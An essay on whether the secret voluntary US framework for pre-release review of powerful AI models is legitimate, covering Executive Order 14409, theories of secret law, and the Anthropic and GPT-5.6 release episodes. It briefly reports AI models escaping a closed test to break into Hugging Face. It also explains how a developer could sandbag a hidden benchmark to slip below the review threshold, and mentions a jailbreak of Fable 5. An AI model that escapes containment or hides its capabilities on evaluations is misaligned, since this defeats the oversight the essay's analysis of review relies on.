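# Whether secret voluntary rules can legitimately govern the release of powerful AI systems

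## How to judge a release rule the public cannot read

Since August 2026 the United States has had voluntary rules for examining the most capable American AI models before the public can use them. The rules are in a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated July 31, 2026. The White House has declined to publish it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal agency records. In October the government withheld the document in full, along with 29 related records, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

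The companies that joined the arrangement know roughly what it contains. When Fortune published *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* in August 2026, the public and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covers, what thresholds apply, or which organisations are the "trusted partners" that receive powerful models early.

Political theorists call a rule legitimate when the people who live with it have good reason to accept it as an exercise of rightful authority, even if they think it mistaken. Whether the rule is wise is a separate question. A committee of experts could write an excellent framework in secret, and the public might still lack good reason to accept its authority. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about secret rules, but mostly with statutes and spying in mind, so we need to work out which of their arguments apply to an agreement about software.

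### What "release" and "voluntary" mean

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that a developer produces by training a program on data. At first only the developer's own staff use it, for testing and often for daily work. The developer then gives access to selected outsiders, such as security companies, big customers or government testers. The next stage is general availability, when anyone with an account can use the model. The weights stay on the developer's servers, so the company can still watch for misuse, tighten a safeguard or switch the model off. Some developers also post the weights for download, after which no one can take the model back.

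A government that wants to examine a model before its public release has to act in the first two stages. The framework arranges this access for models whose weights stay with the developer. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework places no restriction on open, downloadable models once they are released. A pre-release review delays the product, and if trusted partners have the model while officials examine it, they can use the new capability while other organisations have to wait.

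A rule is voluntary when no law requires anyone to follow it or penalizes those who decline. Many useful rules are voluntary, including many technical standards. But a company can have strong reasons to follow a voluntary rule, particularly when the government that wrote it also awards contracts and controls exports. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". If developers in practice wait for an approval that the law does not require, the result is de facto licensing. The plaintiff in the FOIA suit alleges something close to that, a "secret de facto regulatory regime", as quoted in Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. So far this is one side's allegation, and settling it requires evidence of how companies and officials behaved.

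### Four things a government can hide

Secrecy can cover a rule's existence, its text, the test it applies, or single decisions under it. With tax audits, for example, everyone knows that they happen, and anyone can read the law that governs them. The formula that selects suspicious returns is secret, because a cheat who knew it would write a return that avoided selection. Whether a particular person is under audit is also secret, to protect that person.

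The public knows the AI framework exists but cannot read its text. The Next Web reported that the government has also classified the benchmarks that measure a model's hacking ability and the threshold above which the framework covers a model.

The best arguments for secrecy apply to the test and to decisions about individual models. A developer who knows the exact threshold can train a model to score just below it. A hostile intelligence service that knows the benchmarks learns which attacks American officials can recognise. A written decision about one model may describe an unrepaired weakness or a company's engineering. It is much less clear that these arguments justify keeping the text of the rule secret, since the text sets out who submits what to whom, by when, and what happens next.

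In *The New Era of Secret Law*, a Brennan Center for Justice report, Goitein (2016) argued that officials should rarely need to withhold rules and regulations, because these give general direction and leave out the names, dates, targets and sources of particular operations. The legal scholar Dakota Rudesill makes the same distinction between "secret law" and "secret fact". Goitein concedes that the two are often intertwined in one document, and a court has let the CIA withhold a legal memorandum on that ground. But how closely they are intertwined depends partly on how the document is drafted. After leaks and official releases made its earlier opinions public, the court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance began writing some new ones with publication in mind.

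Governments also argue that publishing even a general rule can alert people to a kind of activity they had not suspected. Goitein thinks this argument would equally justify keeping the wiretap statutes secret, yet Congress publishes them and nobody in the intelligence agencies objects. The argument is weak here in any case, because the White House has already announced that the reviews exist.

### State secrets and business secrets

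Presidents set up the classification system through published executive orders. The president, the heads of certain agencies, and officials they delegate the power to may classify information if they can reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security. The three levels are Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Reading classified information requires a security clearance and a reason to know it. Goitein recounts that the system began with Franklin Roosevelt's 1940 order, which covered only the military, and that Harry Truman extended the power to almost every federal agency in 1951. The order in force when she wrote did not exempt rules from classification.

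Confidential business information, unlike classified information, comes from a company and is protected to keep competitors from gaining an advantage. Officials who receive it must generally keep it secret, but the company may publish it at any time, which it may not do with a classified threshold. Reviews of AI models involve both kinds of secret, since the model's design belongs to its developer and the threshold belongs to the state. When the government withheld the framework itself, it cited classification, other secrecy statutes and the privacy of internal deliberation, but not the FOIA exemption for trade secrets.

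### Why an unpublished rule is suspect

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller made the classic argument against secret law in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958). He discussed a report that the Nazi government had made killings in concentration camps "lawful" by a secret enactment. Fuller thought it absurd to suggest that German courts after the war should have searched Hitler's files for unpublished laws to decide what rights citizens had, and wrote that there can be "no greater legal monstrosity than a secret statute". On the same page he made a milder remark that fits modern government better. He noted that officials often issue unpublished directions in good faith, regarding them as internal housekeeping, but that an agency's internal procedures may seriously affect citizens' rights and interests.

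In a later book, *The Morality of Law*, Fuller described a king named Rex who fails in eight ways to make law. *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) summarises the second as a failure to publicise the rules "or at least to make available to the affected party" what the king expects of them. Fuller argued that nobody can have a moral duty to obey a rule that the ruler keeps from them, and that a system whose subjects have no duty to obey is not a legal system.

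*Fuller on Law and Morality* (2024), Pomona College's course notes on the book, rejects the second step on the ground that a state can have real laws that nobody is morally obliged to obey. The notes add that a villain who wants his henchmen to do evil would also need to give them clear, known orders, so publicity may be necessary for effective command and have nothing to do with morality. These are good objections to the claim that a secret rule is not law, but they do not refute the claim about duty, which is the one that matters for legitimacy.

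Fuller also had reasons for publishing laws besides warning the people who must comply. Goitein quotes him as saying that publication opens laws to public criticism, and that without it there is no check against officials disregarding the laws they apply. He thought publication was worth the trouble even if only one person in a hundred read the laws. A government that shows a rule only to the regulated companies gives them notice, but it gets neither public criticism of the rule nor this check on its officials.

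In 1795, Immanuel Kant proposed a test that applies whether or not a rule counts as law. He wrote that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle on which the person acts, is incompatible with being made public. He reasoned that "a maxim which I cannot divulge without defeating my own purpose", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, must stay secret to succeed, and that if disclosure would inevitably turn everyone against the plan, the plan must threaten everyone with injustice. The test can show that an action is wrong but not that it is right, and it applies to the maxim rather than to each act, so it may leave room for secrecy in practice.

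Under that reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, a police force may hide an undercover officer's identity as long as it could openly defend using undercover officers.

The principle "delay a release while officials look for dangerous hacking ability" passes easily, and the White House has announced roughly that. "Delay the releases of companies that have annoyed us" would fail, but an outsider who sees only a delay cannot tell which principle was behind it.

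Dennis Thompson, a political scientist, argues in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that a government may keep a first-order secret, such as the content of a policy, if it is open at the second order, about the decision to keep the secret and the grounds for it. Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* (2010) gives the published order on classification as an example. Citizens cannot read the classified files, but they can read and dispute the rules that made them secret. Pozen also shows a limit of the idea. Americans in the Second World War knew that their government had military secrets, but that knowledge did nothing to prepare them for radiation experiments on human subjects. General permission to keep secrets is not consent to whatever those secrets contain. President Trump's order of June 2026 warned the public that the benchmarking process might be classified, which is second-order publicity for the test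 but not yet a justification for withholding the text.

Pozen offers a way to measure how deep a secret is. He builds on the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who wrote about secrets between private parties. If an employee knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her, the secret is shallow, and she can ask what happened. If she does not know there was a meeting, the secret is deep, and she cannot ask. Pozen adapts this contrast to governments as a scale with four measures: how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and how early they learn it. The AI framework is shallow by the first measure, because anyone who reads the news knows it exists. It does worse on the others. Outsiders can estimate its content only from press reports. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, but the public had no such chance while the terms could still change.

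Pozen grants that state secrets can keep plans from adversaries, let officials deliberate and negotiate frankly, protect privacy, and save the cost of reviewing documents one by one. He finds these arguments for secrecy much harder to make for deep secrets than for shallow ones. But Condon (2014), in *Illegal Secrets*, stresses that a government can hide illegal acts behind even a shallow secret, one whose existence everyone knows.

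Rudesill, in a passage that the Federation of American Scientists quotes, defines secret law as "legal authorities that require compliance" and that the government withholds from the public. *Coming to Terms with Secret Law* (Rudesill 2015) found examples in all three branches of the US government. Goitein counts as law any government pronouncement that officials treat as binding and that sets a standard for future conduct. She found 807 secret US agreements with other countries between 2004 and 2014, 42 percent of the total. She thinks secret law is worse than secret action because a rule lasts longer and governs more cases, so a mistake in it does more harm.

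### The reply from consent

A defender of the framework can accept all of this but argue that it doesn't apply. Fuller, Rudesill and Goitein write about law, which is coercive, whereas the framework is an arrangement between a government and companies that are free to leave. Governments routinely sign confidential contracts, and no one calls those secret law. Fuller also asks that rules reach "at least" the affected party, and the companies have seen the document. A closed arrangement may also work better, because a developer will speak more frankly about a dangerous model if its remarks are kept confidential.

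This is a good reply if the framework really is an agreement between willing parties. That requires, among other things, that a company can refuse without suffering for it, which the label "voluntary" does not establish. A federal appeals court that Goitein cites treats an agency's pronouncement as binding if it looks binding on its face or if the agency applies it that way, so a rule can count as binding even when its text says it has no force.

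The companies must also know what they have agreed to. White House officials presented the final document at a meeting in early August but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies that attended are essentially relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A company that was not briefed is worse off. It could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

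The most doubtful assumption is that the agreement affects only the parties to it. A hospital may have to wait for a security tool that a trusted partner already uses, and a badly reviewed model may help someone rob a person's bank, though neither the hospital nor that person agreed to the terms. Goitein answers a similar argument, that only officials need to know rules that bind only officials. She points out that surveillance rules impose no duties on ordinary people but still determine how much privacy they have. The same reasoning applies to agreements. A government also makes agreements using public power and on the public's behalf, which gives citizens a claim to know the terms that outsiders to a private contract lack.

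So the reply narrows the requirement of publicity but does not remove it. A government may fairly keep more of the arrangement confidential when the companies are freer to refuse it and when it affects outsiders less.

### Six tests

These arguments support six tests. Each is a matter of degree, and a rule can pass a test on its text but fail the same test on its threshold or on the decisions made under it. A town that inspects restaurants before they open serves as an example for all six.

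*Publicity* means that the people a rule affects can read it, whether or not it binds them. The town, for example, posts its hygiene code online but does not disclose the dates of its inspections. Fuller demands this kind of publicity. Manes (2018) argues in *Secret Law* that officials who cannot fully meet this demand should at least keep no secrets about the scope of secret law.

*Legal authority.* Officials can point to a public law that gives them the power they are using. The town's inspector works under an ordinance that covers only kitchens, so the inspector cannot delay an opening over the awning's colour. Manes wants public rules to govern secret ones, and the constitutional scholar Heidi Kitrosser argues that the executive may carry out a law in secret only if the law itself is public.

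*Reasons.* Officials explain in public what the rule is for and why any part of it must stay secret. The town, for example, says it hides the inspection dates because cooks would otherwise clean only for the visit. Kant's and Thompson's arguments both support giving this kind of explanation, and critics can also check it.

*Chance to contest.* Someone harmed by a decision can appeal to a person who can change it, and can do so soon enough to matter. An owner who is told that her refrigerator is too warm can take her own readings to an appeals board before the summer season ends. Scheppele's employee likewise needs to know about the meeting so that she can do something about it.

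*Equal access* means that everyone in the same position gets the same information on the same terms. For example, a new noodle shop receives the inspector's checklist on the same day as the hotel chain. If Fuller's "affected party" is the right audience for a rule, that audience includes affected parties who were not invited to meetings about the rule.

*Outside review.* Someone independent of the officials who apply the rule can read all of it, including the decisions, and can act on what they find. The town's auditor can open the inspector's files and report to the council. In a 2016 brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, Rudesill wanted Congress to see all secret law and such law to expire after a fairly short time, such as four years. Goitein agrees that other branches should see secret law but doubts that this is enough. She cites Jack Goldsmith, a former head of the Justice Department's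 Office of Legal Counsel, who observed that intelligence committees have little incentive to pick secret fights with the executive, because voters never hear about those fights and so give legislators no credit for them.

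## Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

The framework is the latest of several voluntary arrangements between the US government and AI developers, and the public could read the earliest. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made promises to the Biden administration that included testing their models for security risks before release. Eight more joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) set out the promises and the companies' intention to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

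In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the government's AI testing centre, access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every leading developer. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

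By then hacking had become the main worry. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos Preview model from general release, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. A private company was choosing who could prepare first for a new kind of attack, and officials unsurprisingly wanted a part in that choice.

The White House's original draft order would have required a 90-day review before release, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website. The White House withdrew the draft after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others reportedly lobbied President Trump against it. The government's list of withheld records includes a draft order dated May 24, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The final order, which Trump signed on June 2, made the review voluntary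 and, as a legal commentary on Mondaq notes, shortened it to 30 days.

### Who sets the threshold

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is itself public. Most of it concerns defending government computers. Section 3 deals with new AI models, and it gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until August 1, to set up two things.

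Clause (a) requires "a classified benchmarking process" to assess what AI models can do in cyberspace. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring them. One task might be to break into a copy of an old mail server without help. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) must also determine the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. Its director has to consult several other officials, including the National Cyber Director in the White House, but does not need their agreement.

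The wording does not make clear whether the director sets the general threshold, decides whether a particular model meets it, or does both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as both, which would mean that one official sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Officials are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which gives a developer no right to see its own result. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients that they may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and that the public, which can usually comment when federal agencies set standards, will have no chance to comment on these criteria.

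Clause (a) covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a nerve agent but was poor at breaking into computers would fall outside it. The text also gives no figure that would let an outsider work out which models count. By contrast, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump rescinded in January 2025, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, pending a better definition. Computing power is a crude guide to how well a model can hack, but every developer could calculate whether its model exceeded the threshold.

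### What developers may do, and when

Under clause (b) the officials must design "a voluntary framework with AI developers". Through it a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. It can also work with the government to select the trusted partners that will receive the model early, with the aim of strengthening critical infrastructure. (Elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might need such models.)

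All of these are opportunities for developers, and a developer may decline them. The clause sets no pass mark. If officials watch a model take over a simulated power station on the twelfth day, the order does not specify whether they may ask for a longer review, whether the developer must fix anything, or who settles a disagreement. Olaizola Rosenblat argued in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) that the order built the scaffolding for workable oversight but failed to make it mandatory. The order itself is rather bare, and any rules on these points could only be in the framework document.

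The 30 days in the order come before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", and no clause limits how long those partners may have it to themselves. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, and other reporters mistakenly took the 30 days to come before the model's public release. A developer might give officials a model on March 1 and the partners a copy on March 31. If the partners then spent two months repairing their systems, the public would get the model at the end of May, and everyone would have complied with the order. Those two months, when a few organisations have a capability that others lack, are the part that matters most to a hospital outside the group.

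The order uses the word "classified" to describe the benchmarking process in clause (a), but not the framework in clause (b). Clause (b) does mention confidentiality and nondisclosure, but as conditions on the government's access to a developer's model, and there is no sign that they extend to the framework itself. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), filed in its suit for the framework's text, relies on the difference between the two clauses to argue that the order never contemplated a classified framework.

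The argument refutes any claim that the president ordered officials to keep the framework secret. But Axios points out that the order does not require them to publish it either, and an official may classify a document without a specific instruction from the president if its contents meet the usual standard. Keeping it secret was therefore the officials' choice, which makes their reasons more important.

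### What the disclaimer leaves open

Clause (c) provides that "nothing in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as their authority for a licence, but the clause does not rule out licensing altogether. Officials may have other powers that achieve much the same result.

Section 5 of the order preserves the powers that departments already have by law. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to make Anthropic suspend two models. Under Section 5, the order also creates no enforceable right against the government. A developer who thought officials were treating a voluntary review as a licence could not sue based on the disclaimer, and would have to find some other law that the officials had broken.

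The order names no statute as its legal authority and relies on the president's general authority under the Constitution and the laws. That is probably enough if the framework is only an invitation, because a government hardly needs special permission to offer to examine a model that its developer is free to withhold. Protect Democracy complains that the executive is deciding who may release advanced models "without any apparent statutory authorization", and this complaint is serious if developers cannot refuse in practice.

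### What is known about the finished document

Officials finished the framework on time, according to an unnamed White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). They went through it in meetings with selected companies on August 4. Nearly everything known about its contents comes from unnamed people who attended those meetings or heard about them.

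According to people cited by Axios, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". This is hard to reconcile with the order, which does not exempt open models and bases coverage on hacking ability. The NSA's classified threshold may supply the missing definitions, in which case a company could read the framework and still not know whether its model was covered. If the terms instead have their ordinary meanings, officials have a lot of discretion. Another problem with the ordinary meaning is that a model stops being "state-of-the-art" once a better one appears.

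The exclusion of open models may not last. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported the day after the meetings that officials were considering including them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, observed that the exclusion covers the open Chinese models that worry Washington most. An American open-model company might be glad to escape the review, but it might also lose customers to rivals whose models seem to have government approval.

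During the 30 days, the reviewed model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees would have limited access. Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own. On that reading, the framework would be stricter than its name suggests, because leading developers use unreleased models in their own work and would have to curtail that use during the review. It would also address the danger that a model causes harm before its release, which release rules usually don't cover. In July, OpenAI models, including an unreleased one, escaped a closed test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

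Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. The government then tests roughly what the public will get, but the developer's staff may already have used the model for months, so any limit on their access comes late. Findings in the last month before a launch are also the hardest to act on.

A mixed group of administration officials would run the review, with no single agency in charge, so outsiders, and perhaps the developer, don't know whose decision to challenge. It is also unclear whether foreign governments can be trusted partners, what the confidentiality terms are, and whether the document covers the power-station case. The system was in use before the document existed. Bot Mutiny describes a list of withheld records that includes messages to AI companies about partners cleared for early access. The earliest message is dated June 25, five weeks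 before the date on the framework.

### The reasons officials have given

In August, officials gave almost no reasons for withholding the framework. A White House official told Axios that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The remark implies that the framework was not classified, but it does not explain why officials withheld it. When a reporter asked for the reasons, the White House did not respond, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Officials had told companies that they would hold a public event later that month to promote the framework, so they evidently did not mind people knowing that it existed or what it was for.

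The text was still unpublished when CBS News looked into it on September 10. The government gave formal grounds for withholding it only on October 30, in answer to the lawsuit, including that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". That is hard to reconcile with the remark in August, unless the official was speaking imprecisely or someone classified the document afterwards. Either way, the public went three months without an explanation it could examine, which the test of reasons requires.

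In the meantime, the same White House published another voluntary agreement with AI companies. On September 29 Trump posted "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Its four points concentrate on independent audits and strong internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A defender of the framework could fairly reply that the accord's general promises contain nothing useful to a spy, whereas a procedure for handling dangerous models might. But the accord does show that the administration has no objection in principle to publishing its agreements with these companies.

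People who disagree about how heavily to regulate AI have both criticized the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears heavy regulation, told Semafor that officials were creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, objected that a rulebook known only to technology companies cannot protect the public. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote, in a post that Forlini quotes, that "secret, voluntary rules" are no way to regulate the most important technology in the world. These criticisms address the framework as a whole, and keeping a benchmark secret is much easier to defend than keeping the entire framework secret.

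### The case for a secret benchmark

A test works only if the model taking it has not seen the questions. Developers train models on large amounts of text from the internet. If someone posts the tasks and their solutions there, a model may learn the answers even if nobody cheats, and then score well without being able to attack anything new.

A developer who wanted to cheat would lower the score rather than raise it. Suppose the benchmark has 200 tasks, a model is covered if it solves at least 100, and a new model solves 120. A developer with access to the tasks can train the model to fail 30 of the 120 it could solve. The score drops to 90 and the model escapes review, though it can still break into real computers as well as before.

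An official who relies heavily on this second argument, the danger of cheating, concedes part of the critics' claim that developers are not really free to stay out. Under a voluntary framework, a developer who dislikes the review can decline to submit the model. It has reason to cheat only if refusing would harm it, or if a clean result is useful in itself, for example to reassure customers. The argument from accidental leakage does not require this concession, and it is enough by itself to justify hiding the tasks.

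Secrecy also keeps foreign spies from studying the tasks for gaps. The NSA may have material that nobody else has, such as methods it has seen foreign hackers use. A benchmark built from that material would be better than a public one precisely because it could not be published. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), which calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models, argues that the government's expertise and sensitive data are especially valuable for that testing.

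It is less clear that the threshold needs the same protection. Publishing a bare number, such as solving half of a hidden set of tasks, would reveal almost nothing about what the NSA can detect, though it would also tell developers little about their own models. A description in words would be more informative. If the threshold were "able to break into a well-defended company network without human help", a developer could judge roughly whether its model was covered, while a foreign government would learn only that the US government worries about a capability that everyone worries about. The danger is a threshold so detailed that it amounts to a list of what the agency checks, which officials can avoid by writing a less detailed one.

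Test results are sensitive for a different reason. If a model has found a way into the software that runs hospital pumps, attackers can learn where to look from a report of the test. Thieves can also learn from a bad result which model is worth stealing. The first danger passes when the manufacturer repairs the software, and the second shrinks once the model is on general sale. These dangers justify delaying publication, and keeping some details secret permanently, but they do not justify withholding the fact that the government found a certain model to be above the threshold.

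### Publishing everything except the test

The alternative is to publish the procedure, the criteria in general terms and each side's duties, and to classify the test items and sensitive results. The public document would cover who submits a model to whom, how long each stage lasts, what officials may do with the model, how they choose partners, and how a developer can object. Protect Democracy finds a similar division in the order itself.

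*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes compulsory standards, would go further with the criteria. NIST and the national laboratories would work with defence, intelligence and health agencies to set hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards for each level, and would publish them within six months. The levels would be modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs. Anyone can look up the precautions a laboratory must take with a deadly virus without learning how to make the virus.

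This arrangement keeps the tasks hidden, so test leakage is no reason to reject it. The risk of revealing the NSA's methods is still a reason to keep the tasks secret, and perhaps the exact cut-off too. The worry about unrepaired flaws is a reason to keep the results secret until the flaws are fixed. None of these reasons applies to a rule about who submits what and when.

Other reasons for secrecy might apply to parts of the procedure. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal systems holding sensitive details about many models could become a target, so publishing where reviewers keep a model and how they guard it would be unwise. Naming trusted partners could also direct thieves to organisations with weaker security than the developer's. Both are reasons to remove particular passages or keep them in a separate annex. Officials can revise a published document as often as a secret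 one, so they could still change the rules quickly as models improve, and companies that have to follow the revisions would probably want to see them. At most, officials seem justified in withholding parts of an otherwise public framework. That conclusion could change if the seven pages consist mainly of thresholds and security arrangements, but the reports of the August meetings do not suggest that they do.

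### Checking a test that nobody can see

Someone has to check the benchmark for mistakes, even if it stays secret. Researchers regularly find faulty tasks in public benchmarks, where a correct answer scores zero or a trick earns full marks. Outsiders cannot check the NSA's benchmark this way. The Federation of American Scientists objects that when the same official sets and applies the standard, no independent expert can catch an error, and the public has to take the result on trust.

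The proposal would keep the classification but have the Department of Defense appoint some of its federally funded research centres as independent assessors. These non-profit or university institutes, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work mainly for the government and already have secure buildings and staff who understand both AI and computer security. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. According to the proposal, the extra stage would take time and money, but this would be manageable because the centres already have defence contracts.

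The idea answers the objection that secrecy and checking are incompatible, but it is weaker as a form of outside review. The centres are independent of the developers, but they depend on government contracts, many of them from the department to which the NSA belongs. A centre might find it easy to report a badly designed task and quite hard to report that the NSA had stretched the threshold to cover a company that was out of favour. To report the latter, it would need some protection for its contract and a reader outside the department, such as a congressional committee or an inspector general. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, has called for enforceable standards and independent oversight in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, so such checks have support from at least one person who has worked inside the agency.

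The federation also proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency, publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on the function an organisation performs. This is simpler than its other proposal and requires no access to secrets. There are currently no public criteria, so nobody can tell whether a choice was sound or a favour. Published criteria would let a rural hospital work out whether it had a claim to early access, and let a reporter ask why a company with no such claim had received it.

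## The order against Anthropic's models and the delayed launch of GPT-5.6

In June 2026, while officials were still writing the framework, the government intervened in two companies' model releases. The Commerce Department used a law that carries criminal penalties to order Anthropic to restrict two models already in use. Two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. Nobody disputes that Anthropic had to obey, but people disagree about whether OpenAI could have refused and whether the next developer can refuse a similar request.

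### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend software. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic worked with the American and British governments to look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

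At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, even one working in its own offices. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

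Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. A better login page would not have solved the problem because, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out, many requests reach a model through other companies' software. A sales program in Ohio might send Fable 5 a question from an employee in Toronto without the employee knowing.

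The government acted after it learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or phrase requests to get past its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that this amounted to a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic called the flaws minor. It later gave the same tasks to older and weaker models and reported that all of them could produce the same exploit (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic has an interest in this result, but the test included a competitor's models, and anyone with the Amazon report could repeat it.

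Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who gave Axios a different reason: the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. Repairing Fable's safeguards would not strengthen those systems. Officials had also tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Transformer infers that they wanted Fable withdrawn for everyone and used export law because it was available. The failed request makes this plausible, but no official has admitted it.

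On June 26 Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, in a letter quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, including some from the defenders whom the government wants to help. In August a group of senators warned in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) that AI laboratories might be "overcorrecting" in response to a "black-box process". The letter described a model whose refusals had hindered the investigation of cyberattacks.

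### The GPT-5.6 preview

Two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and that of the National Cyber Director, asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On June 26 OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies.

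Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved these companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* described them only as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". A company can share names with officials without giving them a veto, so the two accounts differ on who decided which businesses got the model first.

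OpenAI did not want the delay. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited preview "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then examined GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given the model a "green light", and OpenAI released it to the public on July 9. A White House official rejected the term, saying "no such permission is required or granted". But OpenAI had said it received a green light, Smillie (2026) reported in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* Lutnick had used similar language about Anthropic, posting that his department had worked to "analyze and approve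 Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The word "approve" was accurate for Fable 5 because a licence requirement was in force. No such requirement applied to GPT-5.6, so the official's denial is legally correct, but we can't infer from it whether OpenAI would have launched on July 9 if officials had still objected.

Altman also said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others. He did not describe the changes, so the public cannot judge whether the review made the model safer.

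Both companies expect the government to examine their later models, but neither promised to wait for approval. Altman guessed that the next launch would go more smoothly and said testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". Anthropic promised early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, along with staff to help the government's testers. It also asked for regulation that applies equally to all developers of such models.

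### How export law reaches a model on a server

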